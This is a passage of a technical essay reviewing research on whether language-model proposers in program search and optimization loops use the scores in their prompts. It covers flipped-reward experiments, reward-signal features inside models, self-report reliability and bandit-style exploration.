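Suppose that without a requested score, the proposer would write a small variation on S 60% of the time, a program with a limit of 8 30% of the time, and S with the penalty 10% of the time. If it gives these programs probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 of scoring 95, requesting 95 raises the share of S with the penalty from 10% to about 63%. If it gives all three the same probability, the request doesn't change the shares, and the proposer still mostly writes small variations on S.

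A Decision Transformer learns the second factor from its training records. A general language model has seen some code next to benchmark results, but its training text doesn't attach a score to every program. The model could also estimate the factor from the scored programs in the prompt, in which case score conditioning includes feature inference. The two processes are easiest to tell apart when the model knows little about the problem beyond what is in the prompt.

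Return-conditioned networks also have trouble going beyond their data. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, note that there is little reason to expect a Decision Transformer to behave sensibly when the requested return is higher than any it saw in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists difficulty with "trajectory stitching" as the method's central limitation. Stitching is joining good parts of different records into something better than any of them. In the example, adding Q's penalty to S would be stitching, so a proposer that reliably does this is probably doing more than matching a label.

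### Networks trained to learn from reward

Researchers have also trained networks specifically to learn from the rewards in their context. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved each learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict every action from the history before it. Training minimizes

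L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where n is the task, a_t is the action at step t, h_{t−1} is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and o_t is what the agent observes now. The agent in each history keeps getting better, so the network has to predict improvement in order to predict the actions.

One test used a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal, where the agent had 20 steps per attempt and earned reward only at the goal. After training on 2,000 histories, the network, with its weights frozen, explored rooms with new goals, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. A version with an invisible key and door has 6,561 possible tasks. The network had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them, and it played almost optimally on tasks that were mostly new to it.

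Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert play only, and it failed to learn from reward in most tests. They then prompted both networks with a partly trained agent's record. The expert-trained network improved slightly and then stayed at about that agent's level, as it would if it were copying the agent. The network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Two networks of the same design can therefore respond differently to the same record of past attempts, depending on what they learned to predict.

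Lee and colleagues trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer on a more direct target, the best action in a given situation. The network receives the situation and a record of interactions with the same task. The record can come from random behavior. To predict the best action, the network has to infer the task from the rewards in the record.

They tested it on choosing among five options with noisy rewards, and it did as well as standard algorithms designed for exploration, although its training never required it to explore. In a 10 × 10 dark room with new goals, they gave it records of random walks that earned an average of 1.1, and it earned 61.5. In a version with three tasks, they trained it on expert demonstrations of two and tested it on the third. The prompt contained only demonstrations of the two familiar tasks, but the network stitched them into a path that solved the new one.

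Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, a slightly modified version of the method is equivalent to posterior sampling. Posterior sampling picks a possible task at random, giving more weight to tasks that fit the record better, then acts as if it were the real one. This is a principled way to use scores, and a transformer with frozen weights can do it.

These results don't establish that a general language model has the same ability, because its training was different. In both methods, every training example taught the model to predict either a step in a process of improvement or the best action available, whereas a model trained on ordinary text learns to predict whatever a person wrote next. Published code is mostly finished work, so it is more like the expert-only data that failed to produce learning, although revision histories and programming contests contain some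 records of improvement.

The training tasks were also much more alike than the problems in program search. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a theory of this kind of training, with Lee and colleagues' method as a special case. It assumes all environments have the same number of rounds and the same sets of states, actions and rewards. In program search, the evaluator changes from one problem to the next, and an action is an entire program. The context is different too. Laskin and colleagues found that their network needed two to four complete attempts, including failures, in its context to learn a nearly optimal method, whereas FunSearch shows two successful programs without their scores.

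In *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 152 papers and found that language models optimizing on their own often do worse than classical algorithms and scale poorly as the number of numerical variables grows. This fits a limited ability to infer which features improve a score, since each extra variable makes it harder to tell which change caused a gain. Programs may be easier than lists of numbers, because a model can use its knowledge of code to guess which change mattered.

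Reinforcement learning could teach a general model to raise its scores, but the habit may not carry over to new problems. Laskin and colleagues compared their method, which trains a network on learning histories, with RL², which uses reinforcement learning to train a network to earn as much as possible over several attempts. Both networks learned to choose among ten options when the odd-numbered ones were usually good, as in training. When the even-numbered options were usually good instead, the RL² network no longer learned from the rewards, but the other network still did. Today's language models have had far broader training than these small networks, so the comparison is mainly a reason to test the habit on unfamiliar evaluators.

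### Reward signals inside a language model

If a proposer uses feature inference or something like it, its activations should contain a signal for whether a score was better or worse than expected. Reinforcement learning algorithms often use such a signal, called the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little in the direction of the error, δ. A scored program has no next situation, so δ reduces to the score minus the expected score. A reader who expected program Q to do no better than program P would have an error of 78 − 70 = 8 and a reason to think the penalty helped.

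In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into features. Only a few features are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret. In the main task, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven rounds were random.

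Llama 3 70B earned more than chance and often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed at roughly chance level. Demircan and colleagues tested how well three simple accounts fit the larger model's choices, with lower scores meaning a better fit. An algorithm that learns from temporal difference errors scored 2,729, and one that considers only immediate reward scored 2,864. The third account, that the model repeats its most frequent past choices, scored 5,745, which is worse than chance, so copying explains little of the model's behavior in this task.

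One feature, about two-fifths of the way through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards partway through a run. To test whether the model uses this feature, the researchers set it to zero while the model was choosing. The model earned less reward, and its choices became less like the learning algorithm's. Turning off the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make its choices less like the algorithm's. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues found in their grid worlds, where altering the activations had no effect on behavior.

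In another experiment, the model predicted the moves of a separate learning agent in a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions improved as it saw more of the agent's history. They were worse when the researchers kept the moves but randomized the rewards, so the model was using the rewards as well as the moves. But a model can predict an agent that seeks reward without seeking reward itself.

The signal also appeared in a task with no rewards. Llama was given a random walk around a network of named points and had to predict the next name. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the temporal difference error for learning which points tend to follow which, and turning that feature off reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Temporal difference errors are useful for prediction in general, so finding them in a proposer wouldn't show that a high score is its goal.

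Demircan and colleagues studied one model and trained separate autoencoders for each task, so the features they found may not exist when a model reads scored code. Researchers could use the same method to look for a feature that responds when a program's score is surprisingly good, turn it off while the model reads Q's score, and check whether the model still adds the penalty to S.

### Do the proposer's stated reasons reveal the process?

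Asking the proposer why it made a change would be much easier. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested how far such answers can be trusted in an evolutionary search that plays the word game Contexto. The game hides a target word and ranks every guess by how similarly it is used to the target, which has rank 1. The search used three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The prompt for a new proposal included the parent's best word and its rank. After proposing new words, the model listed the prompt words it had relied on, gave a reason, and estimated its chance of reaching the top 100.

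Since the reason came after the words, it couldn't have caused them. It might describe the process accurately, or it might just be a plausible story. Pan and colleagues didn't test this directly, but the search copied the parent's reason into later prompts, so they tested whether it affected the next generation. They replayed 754 of these steps with the genuine reason, an unrelated one, filler text or no reason.

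The genuine reason gave no detectable benefit. Compared with no reason, it made the result an estimated 50 ranks worse, with a 95% interval from no difference to 279 ranks worse. Across all three comparisons, the intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 250 ranks, in a game where the worst rank seen was 79,552. When the researchers replaced the genuine reason, the first proposed word matched the one from the genuine replay 15% to 16% of the time, whichever replacement they used. Because the models choose words partly at random, that range is hard to interpret without knowing how often two replays with the genuine reason would match.

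The models also greatly overestimated how well their proposals would score. Qwen gave its words an average 47.7% chance of reaching the top 100, but only 10.0% did. Gemma's figures were 75.3% and 12.3%, and Ministral's were 67.9% and 7.3%. Still, the models tended to give better words higher confidence. Gemma did this best, with a median correlation of −0.45 between confidence and rank (negative because lower rank numbers are better). So the models had some ability to distinguish promising proposals, which score conditioning would need.

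More scores didn't clearly improve that sense. Pan and colleagues also ran Qwen without the evolutionary loop and showed it every earlier guess with its rank. In random pairs of one word that reached the top 100 and one that didn't, Qwen was more confident in the successful word 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Inside the loop, where it saw fewer ranks, the figure was 65.5%. The runs without the loop covered only five target words, and the models faced different situations in the two setups, so this is weak evidence that the extra ranks didn't help.

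A model that reasons before writing a program is different because its reasoning can influence the program. If it writes that the penalty raised the score by 8 points and then adds the penalty to S, feature inference is a natural explanation, but the model might have added the penalty anyway. An experimenter could check by changing "raised" to "lowered" in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the model still adds the penalty, its stated reason wasn't the cause.

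## Does the proposer respond to the scores or only to the programs beside them?

Researchers who removed or changed the scores in a prompt but kept the earlier attempts disagree about what the scores add. One group concluded that language models do reinforcement learning within their prompts. Another concluded that the models mostly imitate the attempts they see, almost regardless of the scores.

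### Early evidence from OPRO

Yang and colleagues' simplest task for OPRO was to fit a line, y = wx + b, to 50 noisy points. The search began with five random guesses, with w and b both between 10 and 20. At every step, the prompt listed the best 20 guesses so far with their errors, and the model wrote up to eight new ones. The table gives the average number of steps before the search found the true values, with the number of different guesses it tried in parentheses.

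| True w and b | text-bison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 (inside the starting range) | 5.8 (40) | 7.6 (36) | 4.0 (17) |
| 25 and 23 (just outside) | 19.6 (104) | 26.4 (79) | 12.2 (44) |
| 36 and −1 (far outside) | 35.8 (174) | 45.4 (142) | 50.4 (116) |

GPT-4 needed the fewest guesses in all three cases. In the case where the answer was farthest from the starting range, it tried 116 pairs of w and b before finding the answer. The smallest rectangle that contains both that range and the answer holds 594 whole-number pairs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can compare errors and propose a direction that reduces them. In their example, the error falls as the guess moves from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), and GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to propose (8, 4) next.

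However, the model could produce the same step by continuing the trend in the guesses, without using the errors, because the prompt lists guesses from worst to best. The researchers didn't test line fitting without the printed errors, which would have been a useful comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested hiding the scores in OPRO's main task, the search for instructions. PaLM 2-L wrote the instructions, and text-bison used them to answer grade-school math problems or questions about sports. One version of the prompt showed each instruction's accuracy as a whole percentage, another showed it as one of 20 levels, and a third left it out. Over three runs of each version, showing the accuracies led to better instructions. Yang and colleagues think the accuracies help PaLM 2-L tell how much the earlier instructions differ in quality, so that it writes new ones similar to the best.

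The version without accuracies still listed the instructions in ascending order, so the drop in performance suggests that the margins between scores help even when the prompt already gives the ranking. But three runs is very few for a search with this much randomness. A small early advantage can also grow, since a better instruction appears in many later prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the accuracies improve a single proposal.

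Listing instructions from worst to best also gave better final results, and gave them sooner, than listing them from best to worst or in random order. A model that relied only on the scores should do equally well with any order.

Showing the model its earlier instructions and their scores clearly helped. When it wrote 50 math instructions at once, having been shown only the starting instruction and its accuracy, none beat the starting instruction's 64.4% on the training questions. The full search reached 78.2% at its fifth step, after about 40 proposals. It introduced the earlier instructions and their scores at the same time, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

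### Keeping every attempt

OPRO drops low-scoring attempts, which gives even an imitator a steadily improving set of examples. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, removed this filter. Their procedure is simple:

1. The prompt contains the task, an instruction, and as many earlier attempts as fit, each with a number marked "Reward".
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. An evaluator returns a reward for the whole attempt or for each step of it.
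4. The attempt and its reward go into the record, however bad the attempt was.

The model works from two instructions: to make an attempt that is completely different from all the earlier ones, or to make one that can achieve higher rewards. In the main version the prompts alternate between them, and in another the model chooses which to follow. Nothing in the loop selects for good attempts, so if later attempts are better, the model must have responded to something in the record.

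One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played, and separate calls to GPT-4.1 rewarded each step with 3 if 24 could certainly still be reached from the remaining numbers, 1 if it was likely, and 0 if it was impossible. After 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the alternating version had solved 90% and the version in which the model chose had solved 84%. Independent attempts, with the best one picked using the true answer, solved 49%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own work, solved 47%, and Reflexion, in which it writes a reflection on what went wrong, solved 44%.

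These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt so far was correct, so a method that produces more varied attempts has an advantage even if it learns nothing from rewards. Half of the prompts in the alternating version asked for variety, whereas a model making independent attempts can repeat the same wrong answer 50 times.

Song and colleagues ran a version that always asked for a different attempt and gave no rewards. It did significantly worse, so variety alone can't explain the result. But this version also left out the instruction to aim for higher rewards, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

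In another version, they kept the attempts but set every reward to 0. Performance dropped again, which they take as evidence that the model uses the rewards. But the model may have done badly because the zeros misled it, rather than because it lacked the true rewards. In the Game of 24, a 0 means that 24 is out of reach, so the prompt labels even correct steps as dead ends. In a writing task they also used, the scale starts at 1, so 0 is below the lowest possible score. Removing the rewards while keeping the instructions the same would have been a cleaner test.

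The rewards in the Game of 24 are also more informative than a single score. One attempt in a sample prompt, for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, goes as follows:

| Step | Numbers left | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

The rewards show that only the last step was wrong, so the model can keep the first two and multiply 6 by 4. A single reward of 6 for the whole attempt would not show where the mistake was, and most evaluators in program search return something closer to a single reward.

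The other tasks gave similar results. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best return averaged 88 out of 100 with rewards in the prompt, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. In the writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences. A language model judge preferred the new method's text to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best independent attempt 94% of the time. On two math competitions, Qwen3-32B answered 33.3% and 46.7% of the questions correctly with the new method, compared with 23.3% and 43.3% for the best alternative. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, however, the new method tied with Reflexion on one competition and lost narrowly to Self-Refine on the other.

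### Recovering text the model has never seen

A model might improve at the Game of 24 or at math because repeated attempts give it more chances to use what it already knows. Song and colleagues therefore designed a task where prior knowledge should help very little. They gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 scientific papers that had appeared after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version.

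The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45, and Reflexion reached 0.46. When the model was shown its past attempts and their rewards, it kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

This is the paper's strongest result, since neither the title nor the model's training data contains the missing wording. But the reward contains some information about it. If adding a term such as "transformer" raises the reward, the real abstract probably uses that term.

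Still, a longer text with more varied vocabulary will usually score higher on recall, because it contains more of the target's words. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing more, without working out anything about a particular paper. It could have learned to do this from the rewards, though that would be a much simpler kind of learning. Its texts could also have grown longer as the prompt filled with earlier attempts, regardless of the rewards. The researchers describe no length limit and no version with shuffled rewards, either of which would help rule this out.

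They also looked inside Qwen3-32B for signs that it processes rewards. They examined its attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the text influences the processing of another. The researchers took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks and randomly labeled every attempt with a reward of 1 or 10. For each head, they measured how much attention to an attempt changed compared with a prompt in which every reward was 1. This change correlated significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads (29.1%), compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among the 597 heads, 249 attended more to attempts labeled 10 and 348 to those labeled 1.

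Because the labels were random, the heads were responding to the number itself and not to the quality of the writing. This is good evidence that the model registers the reward, but it doesn't establish that the reward improves what the model writes. This experiment only recorded attention, whereas Demircan and colleagues turned their reward signal off and showed that the model's choices got worse without it.

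### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, added the comparisons needed to distinguish a response to rewards from a response to earlier attempts. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

Their first experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B, which made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The record grew as it went, and each prompt showed up to ten earlier attempts. In one version the prompt gave true rewards. In another it gave flipped ones, calculated as

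r_flipped = r_max − r + r_min

With rewards between 0 and 1, a program that passed 90% of its tests would appear with a reward of 0.1. A third version showed rewards drawn at random from those that had occurred, and a fourth showed none. For comparison, the model made independent attempts with no record.

The record helped on all three benchmarks, and it helped almost as much when the rewards were wrong. With flipped rewards, the model did slightly worse on the programming problems than with true ones, but it still did much better than independent attempts on all three benchmarks. Random rewards and no rewards gave nearly the same curves as true rewards. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results on ScienceWorld.

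If the model had relied mainly on the rewards, flipping them should have pushed it toward the worst attempts. Its improvement must have come mostly from the attempts themselves, at least in these tasks.

The experiment can't rule out a useful effect, though. It used 40 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each. On HumanEval+, the model passed 3.7 percentage points more tests with true rewards than with none, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. Kwon and colleagues say that even the upper ends of their intervals are a small fraction of the total improvement. But a gain of 13 points would matter a lot in most program searches, so the result is better described as uncertain than as close to zero.

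### Fourteen cases out of 360

In that experiment, different rewards led to different attempts, which then entered the record. Kwon and colleagues removed this complication by giving every version the same five earlier attempts and changing only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 combinations of model and problem, and sorted the results into three groups:

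| Group | Rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did worse than independent attempts | 213 |
| Reward-agnostic | True rewards beat independent attempts, but not both random and flipped rewards | 133 |
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards beat independent attempts, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 combinations (3.9%) were reward-sensitive, partly because in 213 of the 360, earlier attempts didn't help even with true rewards, so there was no gain for the rewards to explain. Among the 147 combinations that did improve, 14 were reward-sensitive (9.5%). Most of the combinations without improvement came from the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B improved on 10 of its 60 problems and GPT-5 mini on 39.

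Even that number is hard to interpret. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true, random and flipped rewards would be equally likely to give the best score, so true rewards should do so in about 49 of the 147 cases. They did so in only 14. Either true rewards were harmful, which would be strange given the other experiments, or there were many ties.

Ties are likely because these problems are short and a model can't do better than passing every test. If it passes them all with both true and random rewards, the combination would count as reward-agnostic. The rule therefore doesn't separate cases where the rewards made no difference from cases where the problem was too easy to show one. The average difference in score between true and flipped rewards, with an interval, would have been more informative.

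### Does a reward change what the model copies?

The most detailed experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeats an earlier program. The prompt contained ten attempts at a programming problem, and Kwon and colleagues followed the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. For each, they calculated

Δ = log π(τ | all ten attempts) − log π(τ | the other nine)

where π(τ | …) is the probability that the model writes program τ given that prompt, and the logarithms are averages per token. A positive Δ means that seeing a program makes the model more likely to write it. They also had the model write 500 programs in each condition and counted matches, ignoring superficial differences in the code.

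| What the prompt shows | Δ, worst program | Δ, best program | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs, no rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Followed program's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The model responds to the rewards, not only to the programs beside them. Every change the rewards cause is in the expected direction. A true low reward makes the worst program less likely, a true high reward makes the best one more likely, and flipping the reward reverses both effects.

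Kwon and colleagues describe the effect as about 14% of the effect of showing a program. They get this by dividing the largest change that a reward caused compared with no reward, 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, by 0.416. This measures the effect of adding a reward to a prompt that had none. Comparing a true reward with a flipped one is a better test of whether the reward's value matters, since both prompts contain a number. That difference is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or about 27% of 0.416. For the best program, it is 0.028, or about 17% of 0.162.

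By either calculation, showing a program affects its probability much more than showing its reward does. But for the best program, the reward raised the copying rate more than the program's presence did. Showing the program without a reward raised the rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its true reward raised it to 3.0%. The model copied the worst program more often than the best when it saw no rewards, and this reversed when it saw the true ones. All these rates are low, and the researchers give no margins of error for them, so the reversal might not hold up in a larger test.

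Rewards could also affect proposals in ways other than exact copying. A proposer that used feature inference to improve the best program would write a new program, which this experiment wouldn't count as a match. Rewards could therefore affect copying only slightly even if they strongly affected new programs.

### Position, instructions and reasoning

Moving a program within the prompt had a larger effect than changing its reward. When the best program came last, the model copied it 13.2% of the time (14.9% in the paper's appendix), up from 3.0%. Putting it first raised the rate to 5.5%. This supports Yang and colleagues' suspicion that the end of the prompt influences models most. It also means that sorting programs by score strongly affects the next proposal, even if the prompt shows no scores.

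But the position effect may depend on the reward. Putting the worst program last barely changed how often the model copied it, from 2.5% to 3.2%. The model treated the best and worst programs differently, but it could have been responding to either the quality of the code or the reward printed beside it. Putting the best program last with a low reward would separate these explanations, but the experiment had no such condition.

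Telling the model to avoid its earlier attempts had little effect on how often it copied them. With true rewards, 30.5% of its programs matched one of the ten in the prompt, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. Setting all the rewards to 0 lowered this to about 27%, and an instruction to try "a meaningfully different direction" left it at about 30%. If a reward of 0 strongly discouraged the model from reusing an attempt, copying should have fallen much further. For a small model writing short programs, this weakens the objection that zeros mislead the model in *Reward Is Enough*'s zero-reward test, although GPT-4.1 may respond to zeros more strongly.

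The model preferred good attempts most clearly when it wrote a short thought before its program. It then copied the best program 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. It may have used the thought to compare the rewards, or just to read the code more carefully. The researchers didn't combine the written thought with flipped rewards, so they didn't rule out the second explanation. This gap matters because most current frontier models reason before they answer.

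### Broken attempts

Kwon and colleagues also asked whether the earlier attempts have to be any good. They took programs from the record of a search and damaged them by shuffling the middle lines, alternating lines from two programs, or inserting a random word that caused a syntax error. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.243, 0.251 and 0.242 with the damaged programs and 0.245 with the originals. Programs for a different problem lowered the score to 0.122, and random pieces of code lowered it to 0.102.

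They conclude that the model relies on the surface form of the attempts and their relevance to the task, and hardly at all on whether the attempts are correct. Part of this has a simpler explanation. A program with its lines out of order still contains the right function names and formulas, and most of the right idea. A language model could repair it, as a good programmer could, so an equally good result from shuffled programs doesn't mean that the model ignored their content.

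It's also unclear whether the original programs helped the model. If they didn't, damaging them wouldn't hurt its performance. The comparison doesn't include a score for the model when it sees only the problem. In the fixed-record experiment, the same model failed to improve on 22 of 30 MBPP+ problems when it saw earlier attempts.

The ScienceWorld results don't support the claim about relevance very well either. When the model was shown attempts at a different task, it averaged −43.0 (standard deviation about 4). When it was shown attempts from its own search on the right task, it averaged −42.2 (standard deviation about 3). Scores can be negative because the simulation penalizes serious mistakes. Independent attempts at the right task, made without any record, gave a better average of −32.5, so they were more useful than the record the model built up while seeing rewards.

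### Why the results differ

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Song and colleagues found attention heads that track the reward, and Kwon and colleagues found that the reward changes the model's behavior in the right direction. They disagree about how much of the improvement the reward causes.

Model size may be part of the reason. GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini produced the Game of 24, ScienceWorld and unseen-abstract results. The experiments on growing records, copying and damaged attempts mostly used Qwen-3.5-9B. The other models in the 360-combination test were either small open-weight models or inexpensive commercial ones, and none is known to have more than 100 billion parameters. In Demircan and colleagues' two-choice task, Llama 3 70B learned from rewards while the 8B version stayed near chance. An effect that is small at 9 billion parameters could therefore be much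 larger in the models people use for serious program search.

The instructions differed too. Song and colleagues told the model to aim for higher rewards. In their programming prompt, Kwon and colleagues told the model that earlier attempts and their success rates would follow, then asked only for code. A model can follow that prompt fully without trying to beat the earlier attempts. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because their ScienceWorld prompt did include an instruction to imitate high-return attempts and avoid low-return ones, and the model still did much better with flipped rewards than with no record. In their abstract, they claim that the result also holds under instructions to explore, exploit or reason about rewards, though in the limitations section they restrict it to standard prompts.

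Both groups used ScienceWorld, but their rewards carried different amounts of information because one prompt gave a reward after every action and the other described total returns. A reward of 66 right after "focus on substance in toilet" shows which action earned it, while a total of 71 for the whole attempt doesn't show which actions contributed.

How much a model uses the reward probably depends most on how much it can work out without it, though the evidence for this is indirect. A short programming problem comes with a description, and a model that understands the description already knows roughly what a correct program looks like. Learning that an attempt passed 80% of its tests adds little, especially if the model doesn't know which tests failed. In the unseen-abstract task, the reward is the only source of information about the target. The left-or-right choices in the experiment by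 Demircan and colleagues were similar, because only the reward made one choice better than the other.

Program search is somewhere in between. A proposer can recognize a sensible bin-packing function by reading it, but it usually can't predict whether a limit of 4 or 6 will fill more space. If this explanation is right, flipping the scores should do little damage when the proposer can judge programs by reading them and much more when it can't. Repeating the unseen-abstract task with flipped and random rewards would test this directly.

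### Wrong labels in ordinary in-context learning

Researchers had a similar dispute over in-context learning without rewards. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. An experimenter can replace the labels with random or reversed ones and see whether the model's answers get worse.

Kwon and colleagues compare their findings with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min and colleagues. By their account, that paper found that in-context learning still works with random labels, and that the form of the examples and the kind of inputs matter more than correct labels. Kwon and colleagues argue that a reward is like one of these labels, so learning from rewards in a prompt is a special case of in-context learning and shouldn't be called reinforcement learning.

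They also cite a counterargument from Wei and colleagues, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), which they summarize as suggesting that in-context learning works well in large models. If rewards behave like labels, this weakens their conclusion, because a finding that small models are insensitive to labels might not hold for large ones.

The analogy between labels and rewards is imperfect. A label is an example of the output the model has to produce, so reversing the labels changes which answer the prompt implies. A reward only ranks outputs, and the model never has to write a reward itself. But prior knowledge can make either unnecessary. A model doesn't need correct labels if it can already recognize a positive review, or correct rewards if it can already write the program.

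The wording of a reward may matter as well. In another ScienceWorld experiment, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Flipping these words hurt performance noticeably more than flipping the numbers had. The words contain less detail than the numbers, so they must have been easier for the model to use. A proposer that doesn't seem to respond to "0.2" might respond to "this program failed most of its tests".

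### Bare scores and richer feedback

If a model has trouble working out what a score implies, more detailed feedback should help. Several systems provide it, though few experiments isolate its effect.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, a system for tasks that have no automatic evaluator. One language model breaks a request into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A judge model marks each requirement as met or not and describes what is wrong. The loop uses the share of requirements met to select parents, while the proposer receives a parent and the written criticism to guide its edit.

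MADE met 61.9% of the requirements in a software development benchmark, compared with 39.9% for the best of three other systems. On a set of complicated instructions, it satisfied every constraint 95% of the time, versus 72% for a single attempt by the proposer's model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the written criticism, because the alternatives also lacked the rest of the system. The judge was GPT-4o and the proposer was the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, so the criticism may have helped mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

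Written feedback doesn't always beat numbers. In experiments by Song and colleagues, bare rewards did better than Self-Refine and Reflexion on most tasks. In those two methods, the proposer's own model wrote the feedback, so it could be wrong and often contained nothing new to the model. In the unseen-abstract task, for example, the reward could reveal the missing text, but self-criticism couldn't. Yang and colleagues tried giving OPRO's proposer questions that had been answered wrongly under the current instructions. The results were about the same as with randomly chosen questions, and the researchers suspect that the errors alone weren't enough for the model to identify the cause.

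Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, come closest to testing the effect of detail alone. They started with AdaEvolve, an existing program search whose prompts already include scores and recent changes in score. They kept its method of selecting programs and changed the proposer's prompt. After each evaluation, ordinary code compares the new program with its parent, lists which functions and constants changed, and records how each measurement changed. The ten most recent records go into the prompt.

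In the bin-packing example, such a record would show that adding the penalty raised the score by 8 points, so the proposer wouldn't have to infer this by comparing programs P and Q.

The programs in this study search a collection of documents and rank the results. The researchers measured ranking quality from 0 to 1 on questions that the search hadn't used. On three datasets, with three runs on each, the average results were:

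| Feedback in the prompt | Score during the search | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.416 | 0.358 |
| Separate measurements | 0.448 | 0.382 |
| Separate measurements linked to changed components | 0.454 | 0.403 |

Since the rules for selecting parents were the same, the improvement should come from how the proposer responded to the extra information. This is some of the better evidence that a proposer can use numerical feedback in real program search. The separate measurements account for most of the gain during the search, where linking them to components added only 0.006. Linking added 0.021 on new questions, but it helped on two datasets and hurt on the third. With three runs per dataset, that part of the result could be noise.

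More detail did not help when the evaluator measured only one thing. On a task of packing 26 circles into a square, the new method scored 2.617 and AdaEvolve scored 2.619. Lin and colleagues point out that with a single score, their records add little to the score changes that AdaEvolve already provides.

The records might also help even if the proposer ignores the measurements, because the list of recently changed functions shows it what the search has already tried. Keeping the list but shuffling the measurements among the edits would show how much of the benefit depends on the proposer using the measurements correctly.

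## Does the proposer explore now in order to score higher later?

A model that aims only at a better next program can keep building on the best one in its prompt. If the strongest of the three claims is true and the proposer pursues the run's final score, it should also try less promising programs for the information they provide. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means sticking with what already works.

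### A choice between two options

The standard test of exploration is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen.

Suppose option A gives 1 point 60% of the time, and the player knows this. Option B is new, and it is equally likely to give 1 point 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so its expected score is 0.50 points per round. A greedy player always picks A and never learns anything about B.

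A player who values information tries B once. Half the time it pays, which raises the chance that B is the good option to 90% and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the player stays with B. If it doesn't pay, the player returns to A. Over n rounds, the expected totals are:

Greedy: 0.60n

Try B once: 0.50 + (n − 1)(0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.50 + 0.71(n − 1)

Trying B scores 0.10 less than A in the first round and 0.11 more in every later one. A is better with one round left, but trying B is barely better with two (a total of 1.21 against 1.20) and clearly better with ten (6.89 against 6.00). The right choice depends on how many rounds remain, even though A and B stay the same.

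In program search, A might be refining the best program and B might be trying an unfamiliar design. Usually only the best program matters, not the total of all the scores, so a bad candidate only wastes one call. Exploring should therefore have less of a downside than in a bandit.

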